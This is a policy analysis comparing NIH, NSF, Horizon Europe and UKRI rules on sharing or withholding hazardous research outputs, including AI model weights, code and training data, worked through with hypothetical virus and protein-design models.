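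The draft comes closer to dual-use concerns in its treatment of human data outside the 11 types. Researchers would have to consider whether the information might cause "group harm" or help someone discriminate. NIH therefore accepts that outsiders might misuse research data against people who never took part in the study, but it has not extended this reasoning to data that could help someone make a more dangerous virus.

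Under the draft, a team with human genomes would also not have to show that its data are sensitive, because NIH would have decided that in advance, whereas the virus team has to make that case itself in 300 words. NIH could compile its list fairly easily because it took many of the categories from the Justice Department's rule. A compulsory list of hazardous data would need a similar starting point.

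NIH accepted comments on its draft controlled-access policy until March 18, 2026. It still calls the policy a draft in its guidance for the plan form required since May 2026.

### Papers

The NIH Public Access Policy gives authors much less flexibility than NIH's data policy does. Since July 1, 2025, it has required free access to papers on the day of publication. NIH made no exception for hazardous papers when it set out which ones the policy covers.

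The policy covers any peer-reviewed journal article that results even partly from NIH funding, whenever NIH made the award. Coverage has no end date, so it includes a paper accepted years after the grant has closed. The virus team could not avoid the policy by using private money to write up its results, because coverage depends on who paid for the work being reported.

NIH relies here on the government-use licence, an irrevocable right to publish manuscripts, which it obtains when an institution accepts its money. In its draft policy, NIH proposed stating this right in each award notice and having authors confirm it when they deposit a manuscript. Some public commenters thought this was fully consistent with the government's existing rights, while others questioned its legal basis or worried about losing control over the reuse of their work.

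NIH's proposed licence wording also let the agency convert manuscripts into machine-readable formats, which help readers who use assistive software and make text mining easier. This is useful for most papers, but if a paper contains a hazardous recipe, software can also find and extract the recipe.

Authors cannot count on retraction to withdraw a paper from public view. When a journal retracts a paper, NIH marks the copy in PubMed Central with a banner and a watermark to warn readers that it is unreliable. This is a sensible way to handle errors, but it does not stop a dangerous method from spreading, so the virus team would have to remove its ranked mutations before acceptance.

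### The preprint proposal

NIH may soon bring that moment forward. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the planned preprint rule in the December 3, 2026 statement mentioned earlier (NIH, 2026). He argued that many manuscripts submitted to journals appear late or never, so the public waits months or years for research it has paid for. He wants people to see initial results whether or not a journal publishes them.

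The statement leaves the timing open, but early reports are more specific. Quinn (2026), in *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings*, cites a *Nature* report that researchers would have to post a preprint by the time they submit the paper to a journal. Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, also expects the requirement to begin at submission, and to cover NIH's own scientists as well as its grantees. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026), in *The NIH and Preprints*, lists four preprint servers that would be eligible: bioRxiv, medRxiv, Research Square and arXiv.

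If these reports are right, the policy would not require researchers to publish, because a team that never submits its paper would not have to post a preprint. But a team that wants to publish would have to decide what to leave out before submission, whereas today it has until acceptance.

This would weaken the journal as a safety check. At present, an editor or reviewer who notices a dangerous detail can ask the authors to remove it, and the public sees only the safer version. Under the proposal, the original version would already be online before an editor saw it. The authors could post a corrected preprint, but they couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Any effective check would have to come from the authors, their university or the preprint server.

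Servers would need staff to do that work for every NIH-funded manuscript. Marcum, a board member of the preprint advocacy group ASAPbio, supports the proposal but urges NIH to fund preprint servers and the networks that review preprints. Marcum's argument is about general running costs, which screening for misuse would increase.

The director's statement contains no exception for hazardous results. Bhattacharya accepts, without giving examples, that there are "valid reasons" why some findings never reach a peer-reviewed journal, and NIH could base an exception on that remark in a draft policy. As Marcum explains, the law behind the Public Access Policy covers peer-reviewed manuscripts, and NIH has so far treated preprints as optional. A preprint requirement would therefore be mainly NIH's own creation, and NIH would probably be legally free to exempt whatever it chose.

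Under NIH's current guidance, researchers must share the data behind a finding by the end of the grant, or earlier if the finding appears in a journal article. A preprint alone does not bring the deadline forward. The virus team might therefore have to publish its method early, but it could withhold the genomes and measurements for longer.

Critics have so far focused on quality. Quinn quotes Elizabeth Jacobs, a professor emerita at the University of Arizona, who called the proposal "a terrible policy" and argued that bad actors in the life sciences use preprints to make poor work look legitimate. When NIH opens the draft for public comment, researchers worried about hazardous results could ask whether a redacted preprint would satisfy the rule if the journal's reviewers saw the full manuscript in confidence. They could also ask whether authors would still be in breach if a server refused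 to post their paper because it was too dangerous.

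## What must EU-funded researchers share, and what may they keep closed?

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, imposes a broader duty than the US agencies do, because grant holders must make their results public whether or not they write a paper. But it also allows more reasons for keeping data closed than NIH does, and largely lets grant holders decide when those reasons apply. As at NIH and the NSF, no exception allows them to keep a peer-reviewed paper closed once it is published.

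The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sets these terms in a standard contract, which universities and companies usually sign as a consortium. The current version, *HE MGA* (2026), dates from June 1, 2026. Article 17 covers publicity in general terms, and Annex 5 has the detailed rules on open science. The Commission's official guide to the contract, *AGA — Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025), gives worked examples.

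### The duty to make results public

Article 17 requires grant holders to promote their project and its results to the media, the public and other audiences. They must inform the Commission before any publicity they expect to have a major media impact. Annex 5 adds a firmer duty to disseminate results "as soon as feasible, in a publicly available format". The contract defines results as any data, know-how or information the project produces, so the duty covers the virus team's ranked list of mutations as well as its method.

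Grant holders can choose how to share their results. According to the European Commission, a website or a conference talk is enough, so they don't have to write a paper. This choice makes the duty wider than the NSF's expectation that researchers submit significant findings for publication, but also easier to satisfy.

Intellectual property protection, security rules and "legitimate interests" limit the duty to disseminate results. The Commission's guide goes further and rules out dissemination if a result needs protection as a trade secret, or if making it public would conflict with another grant obligation, such as one on security. The contract requires dissemination "as soon as feasible" but sets no deadline. If the virus team waited six months while vaccine makers acted on its predictions, the Commission would find it hard to call that a breach.

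A team must also give its consortium partners 15 days' notice before it disseminates anything, and any partner can object if disclosure would significantly harm its own legitimate interests. The guide's example remedies are leaving out some data or postponing dissemination, which a team worried about misuse would also do. But its examples of harm all concern trade secrets and patents. A partner worried about public safety would have to argue that its own interests were at stake, unless the consortium's internal agreement included a broader right to object.

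### Papers

Authors must place a copy of every peer-reviewed publication in a trusted repository by the day of publication, and the copy must be free to read immediately. Articles must carry a Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY) licence, the Plan S default, or an equivalent. The journal itself may stay behind a paywall.

Annex 5 makes no exceptions to this rule. The grounds for closing data do not apply to papers, and the limits on dissemination help only before publication. The licence makes a mistaken publication harder to undo, because the authors cannot withdraw permission from people who have already copied the paper.

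The Commission requires open access only for peer-reviewed publications and encourages it for others, so the virus team could circulate a technical report among vaccine makers without breaking the rule on papers.

The repository must contain information about any output or tool that readers need to validate the paper's conclusions, including a description and how to get access. If the virus team published its finding but redacted the ranked list, it would probably still have to mention that the list exists. It would not have to share the list, because the European Commission only recommends open access to such material, and only where no legitimate interest or constraint prevents it.

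### Data

For data, Horizon Europe's principle is "as open as possible as closed as necessary". The grant holder writes a data management plan, normally within six months of signing the grant, and deposits the data in a trusted repository by the end of the project at the latest. Data behind a paper should be there by publication. Open access is the default, but Annex 5 lifts it on two grounds:

- Opening the data would be "against the beneficiary's legitimate interests, including regarding commercial exploitation". (A beneficiary is an organisation that receives the grant.)
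- It would be "contrary to any other constraints, in particular the EU competitive interests" or the beneficiary's own obligations under the contract.

The words "in particular" also precede the whole list, so other grounds are possible. Under the second ground, the European Commission lists data protection, privacy, confidentiality, trade secrets, security rules and intellectual property. One of its examples of a valid justification is a project related to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, whose data should stay closed if opening it would put those aims at risk.

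The beneficiary first decides whether an exception applies and must justify that decision in the data management plan. Unlike most US applicants, a Horizon Europe team delivers its plan after the grant has started. Annex 5 contains no separate step for approving an exception, but the Commission can challenge the decision when it reviews the project and can reduce the grant if it finds a breach.

The team must update the plan at the end of the project, halfway through if the project lasts more than a year, and whenever something significant changes. The guide counts a change in access to the data as significant. If the virus team realised in its second year that its predictions were dangerous, it could close the dataset and explain why in the next version of the plan. But the Commission encourages teams to publish these plans, so the team might have to restrict the plan as well.

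Researchers who keep a dataset closed must usually still deposit it. The files in the repository are inaccessible, but a public catalogue entry lets others find out that they exist. Where security rules apply, the team can delay the deposit beyond the end of the project, and it can also hide the catalogue entry if there are compelling reasons.

Some calls for proposals also require researchers to give others access to the data needed to check a paper. Access can be physical or digital, and the European Commission lets researchers protect the data with confidentiality agreements. The virus team could therefore arrange a confidential outside test, as it could under DOE's rules.

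Calls can also include an emergency clause, which the Commission intends to use widely. If the Commission invokes it in a public emergency, teams must immediately post any research output it requests, free for everyone. A team with a legitimate interest in refusing must instead license the output, on fair terms, to organisations that need it to deal with the emergency. In a pandemic, the Commission could request the virus team's full list. The clause does not repeat the exception for "other constraints", so the team would have to argue that the danger of misuse gives it a legitimate interest in refusing. If the Commission agreed, the list would go only to vaccine makers, which is close to what the team wanted.

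### Is the closing clause too loose, or too vague?

Supporters of open data have good reason to think these grounds are too loose. A university that hopes to sell a dataset can close it without showing that its commercial interest outweighs the public's interest in the data, and the university itself first decides whether the grounds apply. Taxpayers may then be unable to see data they paid for because someone might profit from it.

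One defence of letting beneficiaries withhold data on commercial grounds is that Horizon Europe exists partly to produce commercial products. Annex 5 also obliges beneficiaries to make their best efforts to exploit their results for up to four years after the project, which is difficult if competitors already have the data. But this defence hardly explains why the contract doesn't require any weighing of interests.

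A looser clause makes it easier for a cautious team to withhold data, perhaps too easy. A team afraid of misuse could write "commercial interest" in its plan and avoid a difficult conversation about danger. The Commission would then have no record of how often its projects produce hazardous data.

The opposite complaint is that the clause is too vague to protect a team that gives its real reason. The clause does not mention misuse or danger to the public, whereas the NSF's form has a box for dual-use concerns. Its reference to "security rules" helps only if a relevant rule exists, and a team whose model writes persuasive scam messages may be unable to find one.

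Such a team's best argument probably rests on Article 14, the ethics article, which requires beneficiaries to meet the highest ethical standards. The European Commission lists "minimising harm and maximising benefit" among the main ethical principles. Opening a dangerous dataset would arguably break that obligation, and a conflict with the contract's obligations is an explicit ground for keeping data closed. The argument seems sound, but none of the guide's examples of valid justifications resembles it, so a team cannot know in advance whether a reviewer will agree.

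### The check before the grant

Horizon Europe tries to identify the most dangerous projects before funding them. Applicants assess their own proposals for ethics issues and for security issues, and either assessment can lead to a review.

The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021) places misuse with a security dimension under the security questions, and other misuse under the relevant heading of the ethics questions. The guidance describes research as especially open to misuse if criminals or terrorists could use what it produces, or if it could lead to chemical or biological weapons. The virus team's project is therefore a security matter. Artificial intelligence became one of the ethics headings with Horizon Europe, as the slides of the Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2021) show. A model that screens job applicants and might discriminate against some of them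 would go under that heading.

"Dual use" has a narrower meaning in EU funding rules than elsewhere, usually referring to technology with both civil and military uses. According to *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a Technical University of Denmark (DTU) page for its staff, dual-use concerns fall under Horizon Europe's security provisions, which are handled separately from ethics.

If a project raises ethical issues, ethics panels can impose requirements that the team must follow. They can also do this during the project, after a check or audit. Before starting a task, the team must have any approvals the task needs, for instance from a local ethics committee.

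The security check now covers more proposals than it used to. Under Horizon 2020, the previous programme, the Commission checked only proposals on topics it had flagged as sensitive, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Security Scrutiny*. All Horizon Europe applicants must now fill in a table of security questions, including some on misuse. According to the training slides *Security Appraisal*, proposals on flagged topics go to a full security scrutiny, while officials screen the others and send on any that raise concerns. The Commission carries out the scrutiny with national security experts. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages health and digital grants, explains in *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content* that national security authorities decide which parts of a project need more protection.

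*Security Appraisal in HE* (2021) lists several possible outcomes of the scrutiny. The reviewers may limit who can read certain reports, classify them, or have the project set up a security advisory board. The Commission rejects a proposal if the reviewers conclude that it is too sensitive to fund, or that the applicants lack the skills or clearances to handle what it would produce.

NIH's data policy has no comparable check. But the European check has the same weakness as US data plans, because both depend heavily on what applicants write before the research begins.

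### Sensitive and classified results

The contract has three levels of secrecy for results that should not become public, and they differ in who controls access.

Ordinary sensitive information is anything that a party identifies as sensitive in writing. The guide lists "security-sensitive information" as an example. Everyone in the project must keep this information confidential until at least five years after the project ends, and may share it only with colleagues and partners who need it and have a duty of confidentiality. A team can apply the label itself, which appears to give it a circular but useful argument for closing data. It can mark a dataset as sensitive, which creates a confidentiality obligation, and then cite that obligation in its data management plan.

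The rules are stricter for sensitive information "with security recommendation", a label that usually follows from the security scrutiny. If the recommendation restricts disclosure, the team needs the funder's written approval before it can share the information. Outsiders normally get no access, but the template in the European Commission's *Security issues information* (2022) lets applicants list in advance any recipients who have an established need to know. The virus team could list particular vaccine makers, but it would have to identify them when it wrote the proposal. An unlisted laboratory with a good use for the predictions would need separate approval.

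EU classified information is the top level. The European Commission's example is information that someone could use to plan a terrorist attack. Even project partners need written approval to see it, and the restrictions last until the EU declassifies the material. Subcontractors must be in the EU or in a country that has a suitable security agreement with it. A team that breaks the rules at any of these levels can lose part of its grant.

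Not every project has to go to such lengths. Another set of training slides, also titled *Security Appraisal*, suggests including less detail or replacing a real scenario with an invented one. This could work well for a paper on attacks against a power grid, because readers can learn the method from a fictional network. It would help the virus team less, because their hazardous result is the detail.

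The team may also have to report a danger that appears halfway through the project. Under Article 19, beneficiaries must immediately report circumstances that affect the decision to award the grant or their ability to comply with it. If the security reviewers would have imposed restrictions had they known what the virus model could do, the team should probably tell the Commission at once, and the Commission would then decide whether further measures were necessary. An NIH team could wait for its annual report.

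### EU export law

A separate law can forbid researchers from sharing something abroad, whoever funded the work. Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use export law, requires a licence to send listed goods, software and technology out of the EU. "Technology" includes the specific information needed to develop or produce a listed item, and many dangerous pathogens are on the list. Sending a file electronically to people outside the EU, or making it available to them online, counts as an export. National authorities, not the Commission, issue the licences.

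The regulation exempts two kinds of information that matter to researchers. One is basic scientific research, which is done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and is not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal. A study of how viral proteins fold might qualify. The virus team would have more trouble qualifying, because it set out to help vaccine makers.

A Dutch court read this exemption narrowly in 2013. It held that Erasmus Medical Center needed an export licence to publish experiments on how bird flu could spread between mammals, because the research had a practical aim. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question.

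The other exemption covers information in the public domain, which the regulation defines as technology or software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Once a result is public, people can pass it on freely. It is less clear whether the exemption covers first publication, because the result is not public until the researchers publish it.

This exemption doesn't cover a dataset that only approved users can see, because such a dataset is not in the public domain. The virus team might need a licence to send its list to a vaccine maker outside the EU, but would not need one once somebody had posted the list for everyone. The safer way of sharing may therefore mean more paperwork. But a team that cannot get a licence has a firm basis under Horizon Europe for closing its data. The European Commission gives new export restrictions as an example of something that might stop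 a beneficiary from delivering its results.

### UK Research and Innovation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has rules much like Horizon Europe's. It requires articles submitted since April 1, 2022 to be free to read on publication, normally under a CC BY licence. It sometimes allows a more restrictive licence, but not a delay. UKRI's common principles on data favour as few restrictions as possible but accept legal, ethical and commercial limits, and each of its research councils has its own detailed policy. Like the EU's clause, the principles don't list danger to the public as a separate ground for restriction, though it fits more easily under "ethical" than under anything in the EU's clause. UKRI differs mainly in requiring researchers to be more open about restrictions. Every article needs a statement on how to access the underlying data, even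 when the data are unavailable. The council for engineering and physical sciences, which funds much of Britain's AI research, also expects a public description of the data that gives the reason for any restriction.

### The programme after 2027

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed the next programme, also called Horizon Europe, which would run from January 1, 2028 through 2034. Under the proposal, it "may support dual-use actions". Defence research would have its own programme within a new European Competitiveness Fund.

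This would be a large change from the original terms of Horizon Europe, which required projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. The Commission has already begun to relax that rule. In the June 2026 contract, it applies "unless provided otherwise in the call conditions", so individual calls can allow dual-use work before the new programme begins.

National governments broadly support the change. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) sets out the negotiating text, which ministers agreed on June 26, 2026, according to Brandsit's *Europe has science. Will it finally turn it into a business?* (2026). ERA Portal Austria (2026), an information service on EU research policy, reports that the governments' position strengthens research security and supports innovation with dual-use and limited defence-related applications. The agreement is partial because the budget (the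 Commission proposed €175 billion) and some general rules are still under negotiation.

The European Parliament has yet to take a position. BILL, an automated tracker of EU legislation, showed it still preparing for its first reading in November 2026 (*Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034*). Members raised concerns about the mix of civil and military research when the Commission presented the proposal to them in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*. Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, has proposed amendments intended to protect scientific autonomy and open international collaboration (*Proposal for Amendments to the Council Decision & Regulation*, 2026).

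More dual-use projects would probably mean more results under security restrictions from the start. That would help a team whose work has military relevance, but not one worried about fraud or harassment. The effect on openness is harder to predict, because the detailed rules are in the model contract, and the Commission will have to write a new one for the new programme. It could name misuse there as a ground for closing data. Grants signed under the current programme will keep their existing terms, so a four-year project that starts in 2027 would still rely on "legitimate interests" and "other constraints" in 2031.

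## Do the mandates cover AI code, training data and model weights?

Funders wrote most of their data rules with measurements, surveys and genomes in mind, and a trained model doesn't fit neatly into them. NIH, the NSF and the European Commission have firm rules for papers and data, but looser and less certain ones for code and weights. A lab that fears misuse of its weights can therefore usually withhold them or choose who gets them, but it will find it harder to withhold the data that someone could use to train the model again.

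### Are weights "recorded factual material"?

Model weights are a file of numbers, so they are "recorded", as NIH's definition of scientific data requires. It is less clear whether they are factual, or whether anyone needs them to validate and replicate a finding.

Suppose the virus team reports that its model identifies nine in ten of the mutations that let a virus evade antibodies. Another group that wants to check this figure needs the model the team tested. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data produces different weights and perhaps a different score. Retraining may also cost more than the second group can afford. On this view, the weights are part of the evidence for the paper's claim.

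The drafting history gives this view some support. NIH's draft policy covered material that scientists accept as "necessary to validate and replicate research findings". The final version replaced "necessary" with "of sufficient quality". NIH made the change to exclude unusable data and was not thinking about models, but the new wording doesn't require anyone to show that the weights are necessary to check a finding.

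The case against covering weights rests on the word "factual". A row in the team's training data records something that is either true or false, such as that a certain antibody failed to bind to a certain mutant. A single weight is a setting inside a program and records no such fact, and two models with quite different weights can make the same predictions. In this respect, weights are more like an instrument's calibration than its readings. Replication also usually means repeating the work, for which another team needs the data and the method rather than the finished model.

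The case against seems stronger to me as a reading of the text, but it only helps with the weights themselves.

The model's predictions are recorded results, and once the team has confirmed them by experiment, it is hard to argue that they aren't data. Whether weights count as data could change without a new rule, because NIH's definition depends on what scientists "commonly accept". If a field comes to expect researchers to release their weights, the argument for counting them as data gets stronger.

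### Weights as research tools

One part of NIH, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), directly addresses AI models. It asks applicants to write a resource-sharing plan, separate from the data plan, and its list of resources includes AI models with their "parameter specifications and training protocols". Parameters are, in practice, the weights. NHGRI says resources "do not include data", so its grant holders should share weights, but not as scientific data. It suggests sharing them on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, and expects researchers to share by the end of the award.

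NHGRI wrote this guidance for its own applicants. The virus team would more likely apply to NIH's infectious disease institute, where it would have to rely on NIH's general policy on research tools. NIH's examples of research tools range from cell lines to laboratory machines and don't mention software or AI models, but NIH also gives three tests: a research tool must be mainly for discovery, useful to many other people, and ready to use or distribute. A well-documented protein or virus model would probably pass all three, but a model that works only with one lab's equipment would fail the second.

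Under *Sharing Research Resources*, a chapter of NIH's grant rules, researchers should make tools readily available to "qualified individuals within the scientific community" once a journal has accepted the findings. If model weights count as a tool, a lab could therefore ask who wants them and refuse anonymous downloads without claiming an exception.

However, the lab would have to keep its conditions light. NIH wants most transfers to non-profit organisations to use terms no stricter than its standard agreement for biological materials, and it wants companies to face as few restrictions as possible. But one of its sample clauses lets the owner limit academic scientists to research use and forbid them to pass the material on. The ban on passing material on is essential for weights, because a single recipient could give copies to anyone.

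A lab that does not want to share at all must justify this in its application. NIH's *Resource sharing plans reviewer guidance* allows applicants to explain why sharing is "restricted or not possible". Reviewers comment on whether the explanation is reasonable, normally without changing the application's score. NHGRI asks applicants to consider whether a tool could reveal personal information but does not mention misuse. A lab worried about dangerous designs would have to make that case itself.

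### Code and training data

NIH also treats code separately from data. A notice reproduced by dkNET, an information portal for biomedical researchers, refers people who want to share software, tools or code to NIH "Best Practices". NHGRI goes further and expects source code to be free to non-profit researchers, preferably under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. In April 2026, NIH (2026) gave the availability of data, code and other outputs as an example of what grant holders could include in their annual progress reports. A lab that keeps its code private probably breaks no general NIH rule, but its programme officer may ask why.

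The NSF has a broader expectation that researchers will share software, inventions and "other project outputs" as well as data, within a reasonable time and at no more than incremental cost (MBLWHOI Library, 2026). The list does not name model weights, but they are plainly a project output. University of Iowa Libraries' *NSF Data Management and Sharing Plan Policy* describes the duty as sharing these things as covered in the plan, so the duty depends heavily on what the applicant wrote there. The only fixed deadline is for data supporting a publication.

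Training data are easier to classify when the lab made the measurements itself, but AI researchers often train on data that other people collected. NIH's policy applies to data that the funded research generates, so a lab that downloads public protein structures does not have to publish them again. NSF's rule may cover more, because data "supporting" a paper could include a training set collected elsewhere.

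The NIH policy can also cover the work of turning raw data into a training set. NIH counts data provenance and transformations as metadata, the information that makes a dataset interpretable, and expects metadata to accompany shared data. If a lab has labelled proteins by toxicity, those labels may be more hazardous than the protein structures, which anyone can already download.

### Broader definitions elsewhere

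The definition of data matters less under Horizon Europe, because the European Commission only recommends open access to software, models and algorithms. A lab whose conclusions depend on its weights has to state in the repository that they exist, just as the virus team would have to mention its redacted list. But the lab can withhold the weights if it has a legitimate interest in doing so.

NASA's science information policy covers software as well as publications and data, so it applies to AI code. Because it covers both software and data, a lab that wanted to withhold model weights would gain little by arguing that they are part of a program and therefore not data, or that they are not software since a program merely loads them from a file.

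The OECD's 2021 recommendation on access to publicly funded research data goes further, naming models and code alongside data. OECD recommendations are addressed to governments and are not legally binding, so this one does not require any lab to release its weights. It is more useful as evidence of where policy may go. Rewriting US funding rules to match it would remove most of the uncertainty at NIH.

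### US measures on models and datasets

The White House's 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which is behind the NSF's new data rules, also favours disclosure. It tells agencies to publish the models they used to produce "influential scientific information", including source code where applicable. The term covers information that an agency expects to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private sector decisions.

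The duty applies to agencies and covers only what they possess. If the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a copy of the virus team's model and used it to recommend vaccine strains, CDC might have to publish it. CDC would have no weights to release if the team ran the model itself and sent only the predictions. A lab still cannot be sure that the government won't obtain its model, because NIH can ask grant holders for a sample of any material they developed under a grant, and weights might count as material.

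The order does not require disclosure that the law prohibits or that conflicts with policies protecting national security, sensitive personal information or confidential business information. Agencies also need not disclose the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets. The national security exception would give CDC an explicit reason to keep the virus model closed, which the team lacks under NIH's data policy.

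The instructions are less strict for research that agencies fund. OSTP (2025) told agencies that they "should encourage" researchers to deposit raw data and code in public repositories "where appropriate". Grant terms could make this a requirement. SPARC's *Gold Standard Science* (2025) notes that a second executive order, from August 2025, requires grant applicants to commit to following the administration's gold standard policies. It also quotes a DOE plan to ensure "appropriate public sharing of scientific data, tools, and code" from all the research and development DOE funds.

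Agencies have carried out at least part of this programme. The NSF rewrote its sharing rules. The health department, HHS, which includes NIH and CDC, reported in September that it had revised its scientific integrity policy to support publishing raw data and code, where feasible and consistent with security, privacy and confidentiality requirements (HHS, 2026). CDC's forecasting centre publishes the code, data and methods behind its public health models. HHS presents this as an example of reproducible science and does not tie it to the order's clause on models, so it is only weak evidence that the clause changed what CDC does.

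The other measure is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to AIP's summary, the plan proposes requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research. Funders would also consider the impact of an applicant's earlier datasets when awarding grants. "Disclose" could mean releasing a dataset or only naming it, and the exclusion of sensitive data might cover hazardous data.

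The government has acted on the plan's call for better datasets. NSF started a programme to build national data systems and chose 10 datasets for a pilot that gives researchers shared AI resources. Boston University's *NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific Discovery Program* (2026) describes NSF grants of up to $2 million or $5 million for datasets suited to AI, with proposals due on November 4, 2026. The government does not seem to have put the disclosure requirement in place. NSF's January 2026 rules cover data supporting a publication, and NIH's new plan form covers data a project expects to produce. Neither appears to require researchers to list every dataset their models used.

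### A model that NIH does not want shared

NIH forbids researchers to release model weights in one case, when a generative model is trained on human genomes from its controlled-access repositories. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies these models, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Approved users may share such a model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

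Sharing a generative model's weights could leak its training data. The model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns the training examples a higher probability. Ideally the model does this by learning general patterns, but it can also memorise parts of individual records, especially unusual or repeated ones. Someone with the weights could generate many sequences and search them for copied training data. The reading list in NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) includes work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models in commercial use.

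An attacker can learn something private without recovering a whole genome. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's DNA sequence and wants to know whether that person took part in a study. They compare the probability the model assigns to this sequence with those it assigns to similar sequences from people who did not take part. An unusually high probability suggests that the person's data were in the training set. If everyone in the study had schizophrenia, the attacker has also learned the person's diagnosis.

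NIH called the ban a temporary pause and took comments until July 16, 2025 on ways to reduce leakage. Under the March notice, the restrictions last until NIH issues further guidance.

The notice shows that NIH is willing to restrict access to model weights, and even to have researchers give them up, although this makes papers harder to check later. But like NIH's draft controlled-access policy, it protects only the people in the data, so it doesn't cover the virus team's model. The notice also does little to settle whether weights are scientific data, since NIH was interpreting an agreement about restricted data, not deciding what researchers must share.

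NIH already has an intermediate arrangement for a similar tool, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference panel of other genomes. Researchers upload their data to one such server and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days (NIH, 2025). They can use a panel built from controlled data without getting a copy of it. A lab could run a hazardous model for other scientists in much the same way.

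### A protein-design model, worked through

A university lab might have a three-year grant to build a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. The lab trains the model on public protein structures and on its own measurements of 20,000 designed proteins. Drug developers would find the model useful, but the lab fears that someone could use the weights to design a toxin. It wants to publish a paper and share the weights only with researchers it has vetted.

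Unlike the virus team, this lab knows from the start that the weights may be hazardous, so it can state limits on sharing when it applies for funding. For an NSF grant, it would list the model among the project's outputs, select "Dual Use Concerns" and propose restricted access. For NIH, it would put the measurements in its data plan and the weights in a resource-sharing plan, offering them to qualified scientists who agree not to pass them on. A Horizon Europe team would describe the weights in the repository and explain there how to apply for access. The table shows the position for each output.

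| Output | NSF | NIH | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Accepted manuscript due in NSF's repository by publication. No exception for hazards. | Accepted manuscript, with supplements, free on publication. No exception for hazards. | Free on publication, with an open licence for articles. No exception for hazards. |
| Data | Data supporting a paper due at publication. Limits need a justification in the plan; dual use is a listed ground. | Data promised in the plan due by publication or the end of the award. Limits must be legal, ethical or technical. | Deposit due by the end of the project, open by default. Limits for legitimate interests or other constraints, such as security rules. |
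| Code | Sharing expected, as the plan provides. The plan can set limits, including for dual use. | No general duty under the data policy; best-practice guidance applies. NHGRI expects sharing, or reasons for not sharing. | Open access recommended. Authors must describe code that readers need to validate the paper. Legitimate interests or constraints can justify closing it. |
| Weights | Not named, but probably among "other project outputs". Same limits as for code. | Probably a research tool, for qualified scientists once a journal accepts the findings. Limits need a justification. Sharing restricted if a generative model was trained on controlled human genomes. | Same as for code. |

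Withholding the weights may achieve less than the lab hopes. The structures are already public, and the paper will describe the method. If the lab also releases its measurements and code, another group with the skill to train a close copy could do so if it can afford the computing. That cost may deter most people from copying a large model, but it would deter almost nobody from copying a small one that a student could train over a weekend.

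The lab therefore needs to work out whether withholding the code, the data or the weights would hinder an outsider most. If the model's dangerous abilities come mainly from training on measurements of toxin-like proteins, restricting those measurements would do more good than restricting the weights. But measurements count as data under any definition, so the lab needs the strongest justification for withholding them.

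## Who decides that a funded AI result is too dangerous to share?

The protein-design lab can ask its funder for an exception, but somebody has to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to justify one. The US government has a formal procedure for judging risky biology, but it covers laboratory work on viruses and bacteria and largely leaves out work done wholly by computer. Most decisions about hazardous AI results therefore fall to the researchers and their university, and then to whichever preprint server or journal receives the paper.

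### The 2024 policy

In May 2024, the US government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research likely to provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could use to do serious harm with little or no modification. A second category covered enhanced pathogens that could spread uncontrollably among people. Because the first definition included knowledge, a paper could be of concern even if no dangerous organism left the laboratory. The government expected researchers to communicate such findings responsibly and published recommendations for doing so. For computer-based research, it only encouraged universities to oversee projects whose models might directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

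The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes the order as rescinding the policy, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) thought it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

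OSTP took more than 14 months. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 because they might involve dangerous experiments. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date July 20. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. It counts as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

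- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in natural life
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
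- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A project that only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes can still get funding, but it needs an outside review first. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern anywhere outside the United States.

The "serious consequences" can include an information hazard, and researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a project. The government therefore recognises that knowledge can be dangerous, but the definition applies only to research "with a biological agent", meaning a microorganism, toxin or other infectious material that can cause harm.

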